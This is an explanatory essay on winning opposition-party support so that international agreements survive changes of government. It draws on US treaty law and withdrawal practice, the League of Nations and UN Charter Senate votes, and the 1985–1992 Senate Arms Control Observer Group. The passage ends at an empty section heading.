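# Securing Opposition-Party Support Before Concluding an International Agreement

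## How governments enter agreements and how their successors leave them

Securing opposition-party support for an international agreement means winning over a major party that is outside the executive but could later control it, before the terms are final. This support matters because governments often write agreements to last for decades, while the government that signs may hold office for only four years. The North Atlantic Treaty of 1949, which founded NATO, did not allow members to withdraw for the first twenty years, the length of five US presidential terms. A successor who dislikes an inherited agreement can withdraw, or stay in and stop funding it.

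One proposed safeguard against a later government leaving an agreement is buy-in, meaning support that opposition leaders or legislators give, in public or by vote, after they have had some influence on the agreement or on what accompanies it. The risk of withdrawal now also matters for proposals for a joint AI project, in which several states would develop or govern advanced AI together. A state that puts money and computing power into such a project will want to know whether its partners will stay in it after their next elections. That depends partly on domestic law, which determines whether a government needs opposition votes to enter an agreement and whether its successor needs anyone's votes to leave.

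### Four forms of American commitment

*International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023), a guide for the US Congress, describes the forms a US commitment can take and the approval each requires. Four of these forms are relevant here.

| Form | Who must approve it | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president and two-thirds of the senators present | In practice the president alone, though Congress has legislated against this for NATO |
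| Agreement approved or authorised by Congress | The president and both houses, by ordinary legislation, before or after the negotiation | Depends on the statute; contested where the statute has no rule |
| Sole executive agreement | The president, within the president's own constitutional powers | The president alone |
| Political commitment (not legally binding) | The president or a government agency | The president alone |

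International lawyers call any binding agreement between states a treaty. In US domestic usage, the word covers only agreements that go through the Senate. The president's officials negotiate and sign the text. If the Senate gives its "advice and consent", the president can then ratify the treaty, which means formally accepting it as binding.

The Senate approves a treaty by a two-thirds vote of the senators present. If all 100 vote, the treaty needs 67 votes and 34 senators can defeat it. If 97 vote, it needs 65. Neither party has held 67 seats since January 1967, so every president since then has needed votes from the other party. A president whose party holds 55 seats, and loses none of them, must still find 12 more votes at full attendance. If all 100 senators are ranked from most to least willing to approve the treaty, the 67th is the pivotal legislator, whose vote decides the matter,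 and that senator almost always belongs to the opposition. When a measure needs only a simple majority, the pivotal senator is the 51st, who will usually belong to the president's party if that party controls the chamber.

The second form of agreement is based on ordinary legislation. Congress sometimes votes on a finished text, as it did for the North American Free Trade Agreement, but more often it votes before the agreement is negotiated. According to *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements* (Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith 2020), Congress passes a statute allowing agreements on some subject, typically with little concrete guidance, and that statute counts as full consent to whatever the president later negotiates. A president can therefore bind the country before Congress knows that the agreement exists, and may rely on a statute that a different Congress passed many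 years earlier. The statute can also set the terms of exit, as did the law under which the United States joined the World Health Organization, which reserved a right to leave on one year's notice.

Sole executive agreements rest on the president's constitutional powers and need no vote. The 1973 agreement that ended US participation in the Vietnam War was one. Most commentators confine them to matters already within the president's authority, such as recognising foreign governments and settling financial claims.

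Political commitments have no such limit on subject, at least in the executive branch's view. They create no duty under international law, and a breach brings no legal remedy. They can still closely resemble treaties. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2023), in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, found clauses on termination or withdrawal in 65% of the formal nonbinding agreements they collected. The idea predates the term. As Secretary of War, William Howard Taft defended an arrangement over jurisdiction at the two ends of the Panama Canal as "revocable at will". Later administrations, beginning with his own, continued to observe it.

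### Who may take the United States out

The US Constitution sets out how to make treaties but not how to leave them. The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026) describes how the practice of leaving them developed. In 1798 Congress passed a law declaring four treaties with France no longer binding. Through the nineteenth century Congress often authorised or instructed the president to give notice of termination, and presidents regularly complied. In 1899 the McKinley administration ended parts of a commercial treaty with Switzerland without asking Congress, and over the following century it became normal for presidents to withdraw from treaties on their own.

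The one case to reach the Supreme Court, *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), did not settle whether a president can end a treaty alone. President Carter had announced that he would end the 1954 defence treaty with Taiwan, and members of Congress sued. The trial court held that he could not do so alone, and the appeals court held that, in the circumstances, he could. The Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without deciding the question. Four justices considered it a political question for the president and Congress to settle between them. Justice Powell thought the suit premature because Congress had taken no formal action to dispute the president's authority.

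The prevailing scholarly view is that a president may unilaterally withdraw from a treaty if the treaty or international law permits withdrawal and Congress has not forbidden it. *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements*, a *Yale Law Journal* essay, argues against this view on the grounds that *Goldwater* was a splintered ruling on whether courts could hear the dispute, and that a fairly recent habit of unilateral withdrawal cannot establish a blanket constitutional power. The essay may be right about the law, but a partner state planning for the next election would be unwise to rely on it, because no court has yet kept the United States in a treaty against a president's wishes.

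Congress has tried to change this for particular treaties. In 2019 it required 120 days' notice before any withdrawal from the Treaty on Open Skies, which allows observation flights over members' territory. The following year the Trump administration told Congress and the other treaty members on the same day that it would withdraw. The Justice Department argued that the power to withdraw belongs exclusively to the president, so Congress cannot restrict it. The Congressional Research Service found no earlier public claim of that kind by the executive branch. Congress took no formal action in response.

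In 2023, Congress passed the first statute to prohibit a president from leaving a treaty unilaterally. The law, which began as an amendment by the Democrat Tim Kaine and the Republican Marco Rubio, covers only NATO. A president who wants to leave the alliance needs either the approval of two-thirds of the senators present or an act of Congress. No court has tested the law. Anyone who sued to enforce it would first have to show that the withdrawal harmed them personally, and courts have often found that members of Congress cannot show such harm.

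### Approval and durability

Leaving an agreement can therefore be much easier than joining it. The United States may need the consent of 67 senators to join a treaty, but the president can probably withdraw from it alone. A government that seeks opposition support may want approval, meaning enough votes on one day to bring the agreement into force, or durability, meaning that the agreement stays in force and the state keeps honouring it after power changes hands. These two aims are easy to confuse.

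Winning approval for an agreement and making it last require support from different people. In the approval vote, a moderate senator who is about to retire counts as much as a future presidential candidate. Whether the agreement lasts depends on the next president, who may not currently be a senator, and on the advisers and legislators that person listens to. A bargain that secures the last dozen votes can leave most of the opposition party hostile and its next nominee free to campaign on withdrawal.

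A wide margin of approval in the Senate does not prevent a later president from withdrawing from a treaty. The Senate consented to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with the Soviet Union in 1972 by 88 votes to 2, but President George W. Bush withdrew from it in 2002. A suit by members of Congress failed to stop him.

An agreement can also survive a change of party without the opposition's prior support. In February 2020 the Trump administration made a nonbinding agreement with the Taliban to withdraw all US forces from Afghanistan by 1 May 2021. The Biden administration postponed the deadline to the end of August and then completed the withdrawal. Biden said he withdrew because the Taliban would probably have attacked US troops who stayed past the deadline. The other side's ability to retaliate is a good reason for a successor to comply, and in some agreements it will matter more than anything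 the opposition said at signing.

Approval is still linked to durability. Bradley and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by the political scientist Lisa Martin, point out that partners can learn from open legislative debate how broad and intense domestic support is, which they cannot learn from an official's word alone. A large opposition vote in favour is therefore some evidence that the next government will stay in the agreement, but it reflects the politics of the day and may soon be out of date.

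In parliamentary systems, it is easier to tell whether a government wants opposition support to get an agreement approved or to protect it after a change of government. The government normally has a majority in the lower house, so it can usually commit the state without opposition votes. In Britain and Australia, ministers sign and ratify treaties, and parliament votes mainly on the domestic laws needed to carry them out. An Australian government often lacks a majority in the upper house, so it may need outside votes for those laws. When a majority government seeks opposition support it doesn't need for approval, the most likely reason is concern about what happens after it loses office. An American president may seek opposition votes for a treaty without that concern, because the Senate's two-thirds rule makes them necessary anyway.

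### When to approach the opposition

A government can approach the opposition during the negotiation, between signature and the vote, or after the agreement has entered into force. The timing affects what the opposition can change.

Opposition legislators can influence what an agreement will require while it is being negotiated. They have no right to take part in the talks, though a president may invite them. The Supreme Court has described the power to negotiate as the president's alone, and Mulligan notes that presidents generally do not consult the Senate during negotiations. Many scholars believe that the framers of the Constitution intended the Senate to give its "advice" during the talks and its "consent" at the end. In August 1789 George Washington went to the Senate chamber to consult on proposed treaties with the southern Indian nations. By observers' accounts, the experience so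 frustrated him that he vowed never to return there to discuss a treaty.

An agreement is usually concluded when it is signed, which fixes the negotiated terms. Opposition senators have the most bargaining power between signature and the Senate vote, because the president now needs their support. But they have less scope to change the deal itself, because other governments have already agreed to it. They can instead attach conditions to the resolution of ratification, the text the Senate votes on. A reservation changes the United States' obligations and needs the other party's acceptance. An understanding records how the United States reads a provision, and a declaration states a position on policy. The Senate can also demand reports or certifications from the president, who cannot ratify without accepting its conditions.

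The Senate occasionally demands changes to a treaty's text. In 1795 it insisted on suspending an article of the Jay Treaty that let Britain restrict American trade with the British West Indies, and Britain agreed. Senators can also ask for a side payment, a concession outside the agreement such as money for a programme they favour.

Most executive agreements skip this stage because Congress authorised them beforehand. For a time, many of the authorising statutes let one or both houses veto a finished agreement before it took effect. The Supreme Court ruled such vetoes unconstitutional in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Hathaway and colleagues recount that Congress then amended many of the statutes to remove the veto but left the president's authority in place.

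After entry into force, the opposition has almost no formal influence on the terms. The Supreme Court held in 1901 that a Senate resolution interpreting a treaty already in force has no legal significance. Senators have therefore acted earlier, often making their consent conditional on the United States interpreting the treaty as the president and the Senate both understood it at the time of the vote. Congress still controls spending and domestic law, which many agreements depend on. A government can still usefully brief opposition leaders at this point, since the next president has not yet decided anything, but it is asking them to defend an agreement they did not help make.

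### The growth of nonbinding agreements

Only the treaty route requires a president to win opposition votes no matter how many seats each party holds, and presidents have largely stopped using it. Hathaway and colleagues report that the Clinton administration sent the Senate about 23 treaties a year, the George W. Bush administration about 12 and the Obama administration about 5. The Trump administration sent 5 in total in its first three and a half years, and the Biden administration had sent 3 by the end of 2022. Executive agreements have made up well over 90% of US international agreements since the late 1930s, but their number also fell, from an average of 257 a year under Clinton to 148 under Obama.

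Nonbinding agreements have become more common as the binding forms have declined. No central record of them existed, so Bradley and colleagues assembled one from public sources and from freedom-of-information requests to 23 agencies, three of which they had to sue. They found more than 800 joint statements and more than 2,400 formal nonbinding agreements. A comparison with a complete list of the binding executive agreements reported to Congress between 1989 and 2016 shows that the nonbinding ones were beginning to outnumber the binding ones by the end of that period.

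The count is too low because it misses many agreements. The Defense Department alone identified six thousand potentially relevant documents and had released only several hundred. Older records are also harder to find, which would exaggerate the growth over time. Nearly all the officials interviewed, however, reported heavier reliance on nonbinding forms, which supports the trend. Mexico also relies heavily on nonbinding agreements, which according to one expert make up 70% of those now submitted to its foreign ministry for review.

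The number of these nonbinding documents overstates how much the opposition is losing, because most of them cover matters such as cooperation between regulators and the exchange of information, which few legislators of any party would contest. The more serious finding is that most of the consequential agreements of the last three administrations in the study were also nonbinding, including the Iran nuclear deal and the emissions pledge under the Paris Agreement. When a House committee asked Secretary of State John Kerry why the Iran deal was not a treaty, he replied that "you can't pass a treaty anymore."

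A president can conclude a nonbinding agreement faster than a binding one, but it may give the partner less assurance. Nonbinding agreements are generally easier to leave, because no legal duty prevents it and governments expect less damage to their reputation. Some partners have therefore asked for binding agreements. When George W. Bush proposed a nonbinding agreement with Russia on reducing weapons, Vladimir Putin insisted on a legally binding one, in part to make sure that the United States was firmly committed. The Senate also wanted a treaty, and the agreement became one.

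Since September 2023, a law passed in December 2022 has required the executive branch to report some nonbinding agreements to Congress. It covers agreements likely to have a significant effect on US foreign policy, and any others that the chair or the ranking member (the senior minority-party member) of either chamber's foreign affairs committee requests in writing. Because the opposition always holds one of those two posts, it is entitled to the text on request whether or not it controls the chamber, but the law gives it no vote on the contents. The law exempts agreements made under the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies.

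## The League of Nations and the United Nations Charter in the US Senate

Twice in the twentieth century, a Democratic president asked the Senate to approve the founding agreement of a world organisation. Woodrow Wilson submitted the Treaty of Versailles, which contained the Covenant of the League of Nations, and the Senate rejected it in November 1919 and again in March 1920. Harry Truman submitted the United Nations Charter, which Franklin Roosevelt had begun work on, in July 1945, and the Senate approved it that month by 89 votes to 2. Wilson had included almost no Republicans in the negotiations, while Roosevelt's administration had made them part of the process. People who favour consulting an opposition early often base their argument on this contrast, but the two episodes also differed in other ways, some of which could explain the results.

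### Wilson's delegation to Paris

*Woodrow Wilson, the Senate and the League of Nations Fight* (Wolfensberger, 2011) quotes 1907 lectures in which Wilson himself advised presidents to stay in confidential contact with Senate leaders while their plans were still taking shape. He also observed in those lectures that a president may disclose nothing until a negotiation is complete, by which point the Senate may feel committed whether it likes the result or not. In 1919 Wilson's conduct was much closer to this second approach than to the early consultation he had recommended.

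The Republicans won both houses of Congress in the elections of November 1918, six days before the armistice, taking 49 seats in the Senate to the Democrats' 47. With all 96 senators voting, a treaty needed 64 votes, so President Wilson needed at least 17 Republicans even if every Democrat voted for it. Henry Cabot Lodge of Massachusetts, who became the Republican leader in the Senate and chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, was on very bad terms with Wilson.

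Wilson led the American delegation himself and took four other commissioners. Only one, the retired diplomat Henry White, was a Republican, and none was a senator. According to Time's obituary of White, Wilson chose him partly to make the delegation look bipartisan. White held no elected office and could not promise any Senate votes.

In 1898, President William McKinley sent three senators, two Republicans and a Democrat, to negotiate peace with Spain. The Democrat, George Gray of Delaware, argued in Paris against annexing the Philippines, then signed the treaty and voted for it. The Senate approved the treaty by 57 votes to 27, one more than it needed.

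Wolfensberger follows Wilson's biographer John Milton Cooper, who thinks Wilson left prominent Republicans out of his delegation because he wanted to negotiate freely and expected them to obstruct him. He was probably right. A delegate from the opposition sees the instructions, hears the other governments' objections and can threaten to go home and campaign against the text. That independence also makes the delegate's later endorsement valuable.

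### The round robin and the revised Covenant

A commission chaired by Wilson finished a draft Covenant in February 1919. The Covenant's most disputed clause, Article 10, committed members to protect one another's territory and independence against external aggression. Critics feared that it would draw the United States into wars that Congress had not declared. Wilson came home briefly and took questions from the foreign affairs committees of both houses on 26 February. Lodge, whose memoir is the subject of the U.S. Senate's *The Senate and the League of Nations*, complained that the president had told them nothing in two hours of answers.

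Shortly before midnight on 3 March, with the old Congress about to expire, Lodge offered the resolution that historians call the round robin. Democrats blocked a vote by objecting, so he read out the names of its supporters instead. According to a newspaper report of the time, *League Plan Faces Defeat in Senate*, there were 37, all Republicans who would sit in the new Senate. Thirty-three votes were enough to defeat a treaty. The signers declared that the United States should not accept the Covenant in its present form, though they did not reject the idea of a league. They wanted the negotiators to make peace with Germany first and take up the league afterwards.

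This warning came while the text was still open. Wilson refused to separate the League from the peace treaty, and told a New York audience the following night that doing so would destroy the whole structure. But he did go back to Paris and ask for changes to the Covenant. He described them to Lodge's committee that August, in a White House meeting transcribed in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Treaty of Peace with Germany* (1919). Americans had made four main criticisms of the draft, he recalled:

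- It did not mention the Monroe Doctrine, the long-standing US policy against outside powers extending their control in the Americas.
- It did not exclude domestic matters, such as immigration and tariffs.
- It did not state a right to withdraw.
- It did not sufficiently protect Congress's power to decide on war.

The revised Covenant met the first three. It recognised the Monroe Doctrine, barred the League's council from making recommendations on domestic matters, and let a member leave on two years' notice once it had fulfilled its obligations. Wilson did not change the substance of Article 10. He argued that the council could only advise, that the United States could veto that advice unless it was a party to the dispute, and that Congress would remain free to reject it.

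Some leading Republicans wanted a Covenant they could support. In *Letter of Honorable Elihu Root to Honorable Will H. Hays*, Root, a former secretary of state, told the party's chairman that much of the draft would be of great value but that it needed several important amendments. He noted that former president Taft, who was campaigning for the League alongside Wilson, also wanted amendments. Wilson cabled Republicans for further suggestions and, according to Wolfensberger, adopted several. Lodge replied that a president who wanted the Senate's advice should call it into session.

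The Republicans therefore influenced the text without committing to support it, because Wilson had not asked for commitments in exchange for the changes. No Republican senator had taken part in the Paris negotiations, so none had learned there what the other governments would accept, and none could claim the improvements as his own.

### Lodge's reservations and the votes

After the treaty was signed on 28 June 1919, the easiest way for the Senate to get what it wanted was to attach conditions to its resolution of ratification. Lodge proposed fourteen reservations, matching the number of Wilson's Fourteen Points. One of them, which Voteview's *66th Congress > Senate > Vote 237* summarises in its later, amended form, concerned Article 10. It stated that the United States would accept no obligation to defend another country's territory or independence unless Congress decided otherwise in each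 case.

Several reservations revisited points that Wilson had already negotiated in Paris. He had secured recognition of the Monroe Doctrine, but the fifth reservation, in the text reproduced by Austin Community College, left the doctrine's interpretation to the United States alone. Wilson had also secured a right to withdraw, but Lodge wanted the United States to be the sole judge of whether it had met its obligations, and wanted Congress to be able to give notice of withdrawal by concurrent resolution, which a president cannot veto. Lodge (1919), in *The Senate and the League of Nations*, also required at least three of the four principal Allied powers to accept the reservations in an exchange of notes.

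Wilson told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in August 1919 that he did not object to most of the proposed interpretations as long as they were kept out of the formal ratification. He argued that if they were included, every other signatory would have to consent to them, including the German assembly at Weimar, and other governments would add their own reservations. He also defended the substance of Article 10, because he considered it the backbone of the Covenant.

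Wilson met 22 Republican senators individually in July, with little effect. In September he toured the country to seek public support, giving 40 speeches in 21 days before he collapsed in Colorado. Shortly after returning to Washington he had a stroke that paralysed his left side.

On 19 November, Democrats loyal to Wilson joined the "irreconcilables", who opposed the League in any form, to defeat the treaty with Lodge's reservations. The Senate voted 63 to 30 to reconsider (Voteview, *66th Congress > Senate > Vote 130*), but defeated it again. *If the Treaty is Rejected -- What Then?* (Sunday Magazine, 1919) gives the count for the second vote. The Senate then rejected a version without reservations.

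| Date | Version of the treaty | For | Against | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November 1919 | With reservations | 39 | 55 | 63 |
| 19 November 1919 | With reservations, reconsidered | 41 | 51 | 62 |
| 19 November 1919 | Without reservations | 38 | 53 | 61 |
| 19 March 1920 | With reservations | 49 | 35 | 56 |

The March vote came closest to approving the treaty. According to the Evening Post's *Dead Without Hope of Revival* (1920), 21 Democrats and 28 Republicans voted in favour, while 23 Democrats and 12 Republicans voted against. If seven of the Democratic opponents had switched, the treaty would have passed by 56 to 28, exactly two-thirds. Eleven days before the vote, Wilson had instructed Democratic senators to vote against any version with reservations. President Profiles' *The treaty fight in the united states 1919 1920* argues that he would have refused to ratify the treaty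 even if enough Democrats had defied him to pass it.

The United States never joined the League, and it made separate treaties with Germany, Austria and Hungary. It had helped design the settlement, but it often sent only an observer, or no one, to Allied meetings on it. The State Department's *The United States and the Settlement* quotes instructions from 1920 telling one observer to express no opinion and take no action.

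### Hull, Dulles and the election of 1944

Cordell Hull, Roosevelt's secretary of state, had been a congressman during the League fight, and he wanted the Senate and the Republicans to be familiar with the new organisation long before a vote. In November 1943 the Senate voted 85 to 5 for a resolution supporting an international organisation to keep the peace. A month earlier George Wilson, a Republican senator from Iowa, had proposed giving Congress much more control. Congress did not adopt his plan, which the Congressional Record (1945) reprints. It called for a six-member delegation to discuss a permanent peace, with the president, the Senate and the House each choosing two members.

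In the spring of 1944 Hull began meeting a group of eight senators: four Democrats, three Republicans and the Progressive Robert La Follette Jr. One of the Republicans was Arthur Vandenberg of Michigan, a prominent isolationist before the war. Hull showed them the State Department's plan for the new organisation before he sent it to other governments. He hoped for a written endorsement but did not get one, because Vandenberg and others would not commit themselves to the organisation until they knew what kind of peace it would enforce. They did not try to stop him from opening talks.

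During the presidential election, a single speech could have made the organisation a partisan issue before its text was drafted. In August 1944, days before American, British and Soviet officials met at Dumbarton Oaks in Washington to draft it, the Republican nominee, Thomas Dewey, publicly warned against domination by the great powers. Dominion's *World Coercion* (1944) reported that Hull responded by saying he would welcome a conference with Dewey and anyone else who came in a non-partisan spirit.

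Dewey sent his foreign policy adviser, the lawyer John Foster Dulles. In a telegram printed in UP's *Dewey adviser to meet Hull*, Dewey told Hull that he wanted the result to be "wholly bipartisan". AP's *Hull, Dulles meet today* reported that on the morning of the first meeting, Dulles sought advice from Vandenberg and Warren Austin, both Republicans on the Foreign Relations Committee. Dewey's position was therefore unlikely to diverge from the senators'.

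Time reported that Hull and Dulles met for two hours a day over three days. The meetings began on 23 August, in the first week of the Dumbarton Oaks conference, so the Republicans heard about the plan while the governments were still negotiating it. The Pittsburgh Press' *Dewey, Hull agree on 'waging peace'* (1944) reported that by 7 September Dewey had received a full account and accepted the plans as above party politics. He could still discuss the organisation in public, but he agreed not to make it a partisan issue.

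The administration kept consulting Dulles after Dewey lost. *Memorandum of Conversation*, by the State Department official Pasvolsky, records that in December Dulles told the new secretary of state, Edward Stettinius, and his staff that the country would not accept the organisation without provisions on trusteeship, the international supervision of dependent territories. In the same discussion, Dulles favoured a Security Council rule under which a permanent member that was party to a dispute could not vote on its peaceful settlement but could still vote on enforcement. He had put the idea to Vandenberg that morning, and Vandenberg "appeared to be horrified". The State Department therefore knew of Vandenberg's objection more than seven months before he voted for the Charter, which included a rule of this kind.

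### Vandenberg at San Francisco

Roosevelt made Vandenberg a delegate to the San Francisco conference of April to June 1945, which wrote the final Charter. The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center attributes the choice to Roosevelt's wish to avoid Wilson's difficulties. The delegation also included Tom Connally, the Democratic chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, one House member from each party, and Harold Stassen, a former Republican governor. Dulles came as an adviser. Vandenberg accepted after Roosevelt assured him that he could speak his mind. He was there to negotiate, unlike the senators who observed arms control talks in the 1980s.

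Senator Arthur Vandenberg thought the Dumbarton Oaks draft said too little about justice, and he successfully pressed for the word to be included in the Charter's statement of purposes. He also pressed for what became Article 14, which lets the General Assembly recommend measures for the peaceful adjustment of any situation, whatever its origin. He hoped it could be used to revisit unjust wartime settlements, particularly in Poland. The other governments gave up little by agreeing, because the Assembly can only make recommendations.

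Regional defence was a more serious matter, because under the Dumbarton Oaks draft regional groups could not take enforcement action without the Security Council's authorisation, which the Soviet Union could veto. Latin American governments had just agreed on mutual defence with the United States and did not want to lose it. Vandenberg warned Stettinius to expect a reservation in the Senate if the Charter left the problem unsolved. Origins' *The Signing of the United Nations Charter* describes Vandenberg and Dulles as particularly active on Latin American issues, because they believed the Senate would insist on keeping traditional US influence in the region.

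The conference responded with Article 51, which recognises a right of individual and collective self-defence until the Security Council has taken the necessary measures. Vandenberg, Stassen, Dulles and the British and Latin American delegations all shaped it. The article dealt with much the same worry as Lodge's reservation on the Monroe Doctrine, but this time the other governments had agreed to the solution before anyone signed the Charter.

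Truman delivered the Charter to the Senate in person on 2 July, six days after the signing (Truman Library, 1945). The dispute over Congress's war powers soon returned. UN members were to make special agreements to supply forces to the Security Council, and senators wanted to know who in the United States would approve them. In a message from Potsdam dated 27 July, the day before the vote, Truman promised to submit any such agreement to Congress for approval by legislation. The senators of 1945 accepted this promise, whereas Lodge had wanted protection for Congress written into the ratification itself.

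The Senate attached no reservations to the Charter. Southland Times' *Charter Ratified by U.S. Senate* (1945) breaks down the 89 votes in favour as 53 Democrats, 35 Republicans and La Follette. The two opponents, William Langer and Henrik Shipstead, were Republicans. A third, Hiram Johnson, who had toured the country against the League in 1919, was absent but would have voted no. The Democrats' votes alone would have fallen eight short of the 61 the Charter needed. After the vote, the Republican leader, Wallace White, credited Connally and Vandenberg above anyone else, according to the Congressional Record.

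### Other explanations for the difference

Wilson might have won the Senate vote in March 1920 even without having taken any Republican senators to Paris. All but 12 of the Republicans voting were ready to approve the treaty with reservations, and most of the Democrats who voted no presumably wanted to join the League. His instruction kept the two groups from voting together. Wolfensberger thinks the Senate would probably not have approved any treaty that included the League, but that is hard to reconcile with the March vote. He also quotes the historian Lewis Gould, who thinks Wilson should have negotiated with his opponents in the Senate instead of touring the country. On this view, Wilson made the decisive mistake after the treaty was signed and could still have corrected it.

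Historians disagree about how much to blame Wilson's illness. Arthur Link, who edited Wilson's papers, believed that a healthy Wilson would have found a compromise, and Cooper also gives the stroke great weight. Lloyd Ambrosius puts more emphasis on Wilson's conception of the League, which he had held long before he fell ill. The dates support Ambrosius on the refusal itself, because Wilson told the committee on 19 August, about six weeks before the stroke, that he would not accept interpretations inside the formal ratification. The stroke may have removed the chance that he would compromise later, when the Senate came to vote.

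Republican control of the Senate gave Lodge control of the committee and the timetable, as well as the simple majority needed to adopt reservations. The Democrats had all of these in 1945. Some historians argue that the Republicans would never have let Wilson win a victory before the 1920 election. The 28 Republican votes for the treaty in March 1920 are evidence against a party-wide plan to deny him one, though Lodge himself may have expected Wilson to refuse his terms. Democratic control also cannot explain the margin in 1945, because the Senate had 40 Republicans that July, enough to defeat the Charter.

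The second world war is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. Wolfensberger attributes the League's defeat mainly to a war-weary electorate that was turning inward. The second war had the opposite effect, and Robert Divine's *Second Chance* describes how regret over 1919 helped revive support for a world organisation. Vandenberg said that Pearl Harbor had ended isolationism for any realist. Most of the support for membership was already there when the Senate voted 85–5 in November 1943, before Hull met the eight senators, before the talks with Dulles and well over a year before Vandenberg became a delegate.

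Consultation probably did more than the 1943 resolution to prevent reservations. The resolution was general, so senators who supported it could still have fought over the veto, regional defence and the supply of troops, much as Republicans who wanted some kind of league had fought over Article 10. Hull had also kept the organisation separate from the peace treaties, as the signers of the round robin had asked Wilson to do, so a senator could dislike the settlement in Europe and still vote for the Charter.

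The administration's talks with Dulles also had value beyond winning votes in 1945, because Dwight Eisenhower made him secretary of state when the Republicans next won the presidency, in 1952.

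## The Senate Arms Control Observer Group, 1985 to 1992

In 1985, Senate leaders from both parties created the Arms Control Observer Group, a standing group that gave senators early access to arms talks without making them negotiators. Vandenberg, by contrast, had helped negotiate the UN Charter as a delegate before voting on it as a senator. The group's members followed the US–Soviet talks that led to two treaties, which the Senate approved by 93 votes to 5 in 1988 and 93 to 6 in 1992. People who want legislators involved early have often proposed reviving the group.

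### Why the Senate wanted observers

In the 1970s, presidents signed three arms treaties with the Soviet Union that did not get through the Senate. The 1974 and 1976 treaties limited nuclear explosions, and the third, SALT II of 1979, limited long-range nuclear weapons. The United States ratified the first two only in 1990, after negotiating stricter verification. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Thoughts on Strengthening Senate Oversight of Nuclear Arms Control* (2013) cites these failures as part of the reason for creating the group.

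Robert Byrd, the Senate Democratic leader, blamed the way senators learned about treaties. Members of the Foreign Relations Committee became experts, while most other senators began studying the issues only after negotiations had ended. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Evolution of the Senate Arms Control Observer Group* quotes Sam Nunn of Georgia, a founding member of the group, who wanted the Senate to fulfill its constitutional role of "advice" as well as "consent."

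On 3 January 1985, the opening day of a new Congress, the Senate unanimously passed a resolution by Byrd and the Republican leader, Bob Dole, that called for a team of observers. Secretary of State George Shultz was about to meet his Soviet counterpart in Geneva to discuss new arms talks. President Reagan endorsed the idea, and Shultz told the two leaders he thought it would help unity. The administration was giving Democrats access even though Republicans held both the White House and the Senate.

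Byrd gave two reasons for the group in a press release from Senator Dole's office the next day, *Dole, Byrd Select Senate Observers for Arms Talks with Soviets* (1985). He thought an arms agreement needed a substantial national consensus "to stand the test of time". He also wanted negotiators to hear senators' informal reactions before making final decisions on specific issues.

### Members and rules

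The press release names ten observers, five from each party. The Republicans were Ted Stevens, Malcolm Wallop, Barry Goldwater, Richard Lugar and Don Nickles. The Democrats were Nunn, Claiborne Pell, Daniel Patrick Moynihan, Edward Kennedy and Al Gore. Dole and Byrd, or senators they designated, also belonged because of their office, for a total of twelve. Stevens was chairman and Nunn co-chairman. The Federation of American Scientists describes four co-chairs, two from each party, and lists John Warner in place of Goldwater, so the arrangements may have changed soon after the announcement. GovInfo's index to the Congressional Record for 1987 lists further appointments that January and February, including the Republicans Dan Quayle and Arlen Specter.

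The leaders included senators who were likely to disagree with each other. Kennedy had campaigned for a freeze on nuclear weapons, and Wallop was an early advocate of missile defences in space.

The observers were to consult with and advise the US negotiating teams, monitor the talks, and report on them to the Senate. They attended in rotation. Several went to Geneva for the opening of the talks in March 1985, where they could question the American negotiators and give their views in confidence. They could meet Soviet delegates, but only informally. In their report on that trip, the observers declared broad bipartisan support for the administration's efforts and said they would be as patient as necessary. This probably helped the negotiators, because it gave the Soviet side less reason to wait for Congress to demand concessions from Reagan.

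Most of the group's work took place in Washington, where it held regular closed briefings for senators and their staff. Some staff members could also read classified papers about the talks. This access was important because arms treaties are long and technical, and senators struggle to follow the details if they can't discuss them with an aide. Besides the two nuclear treaties, the group followed talks on chemical weapons, conventional forces in Europe, and missile defence and space.

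Observers did not negotiate. The Congressional Research Service's *Treaties and Other International Agreements* (2001) describes observer status as a compromise that answers two objections to making legislators full delegates. First, the Constitution bars members of Congress from holding another federal office, and a place on a delegation might count as one. When President Madison sent a senator and the Speaker of the House to negotiate peace with Britain in 1814, both resigned from Congress first. Second, a legislator serving as a delegate takes instructions from the president and must later judge the result independently. Some presidents appointed senators anyway, as Warren Harding did when he made Henry Cabot Lodge a delegate to the naval conference of 1921–22.

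The disadvantage of the compromise for the administration was that observers, who did not sign the treaty, could attend the briefings for years and then vote no without contradicting themselves. Vandenberg had signed the Charter, so he could hardly have opposed it in the Senate a month later.

### What senators changed

The observers' influence on the terms is hard to trace because they gave their advice in private. The first treaty to come out of the talks was the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987, which eliminated all US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of roughly 300 to 3,400 miles. According to a first-hand account in The Foreign Service Journal (2012), the US delegation kept a core group of senators engaged throughout, but the talks often seemed to be going nowhere, and congressional interest grew only near the end.

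The American negotiators took Congress's likely reaction into account. Maynard Glitman, who led the INF delegation, gave an example in an oral history published by the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training. In the last days of the talks, the Soviets wanted to inspect any container big enough to hold the smallest stage of the American Pershing missile, but they refused the Americans an equivalent right for the Soviet SS-20. Glitman did not think Congress would appreciate that imbalance. He walked out of the meeting, and the Soviet negotiator soon gave way. Glitman also thought the Soviet terms were unfair, so he might have held out regardless of Congress.

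The clearest case of a senator changing what the administration did came after the INF Treaty was signed. Nunn, who by then chaired the Armed Services Committee, argued that a badly worded clause would let the Soviets keep producing a key part of the SS-20. The administration disputed this at length but eventually sent its negotiators back to Geneva, where they settled the point with some very irritated Soviet officials. Nunn then supported the treaty. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Approves INF Treaty, 93-5*, Shultz went to meet the Soviet foreign minister, and the Senate delayed its final debate several days to await the result. The newspaper also reported that the Senate's five-month examination had found flaws the administration had missed.

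Nunn had helped lead the observers from the start, but he won this change through his committee, when the administration needed the Senate's approval. The group could not easily have caught the problem earlier, because wording problems are hard to find without a final text. The negotiators finished the text only a day or so before Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed it.

### The fights over the INF Treaty

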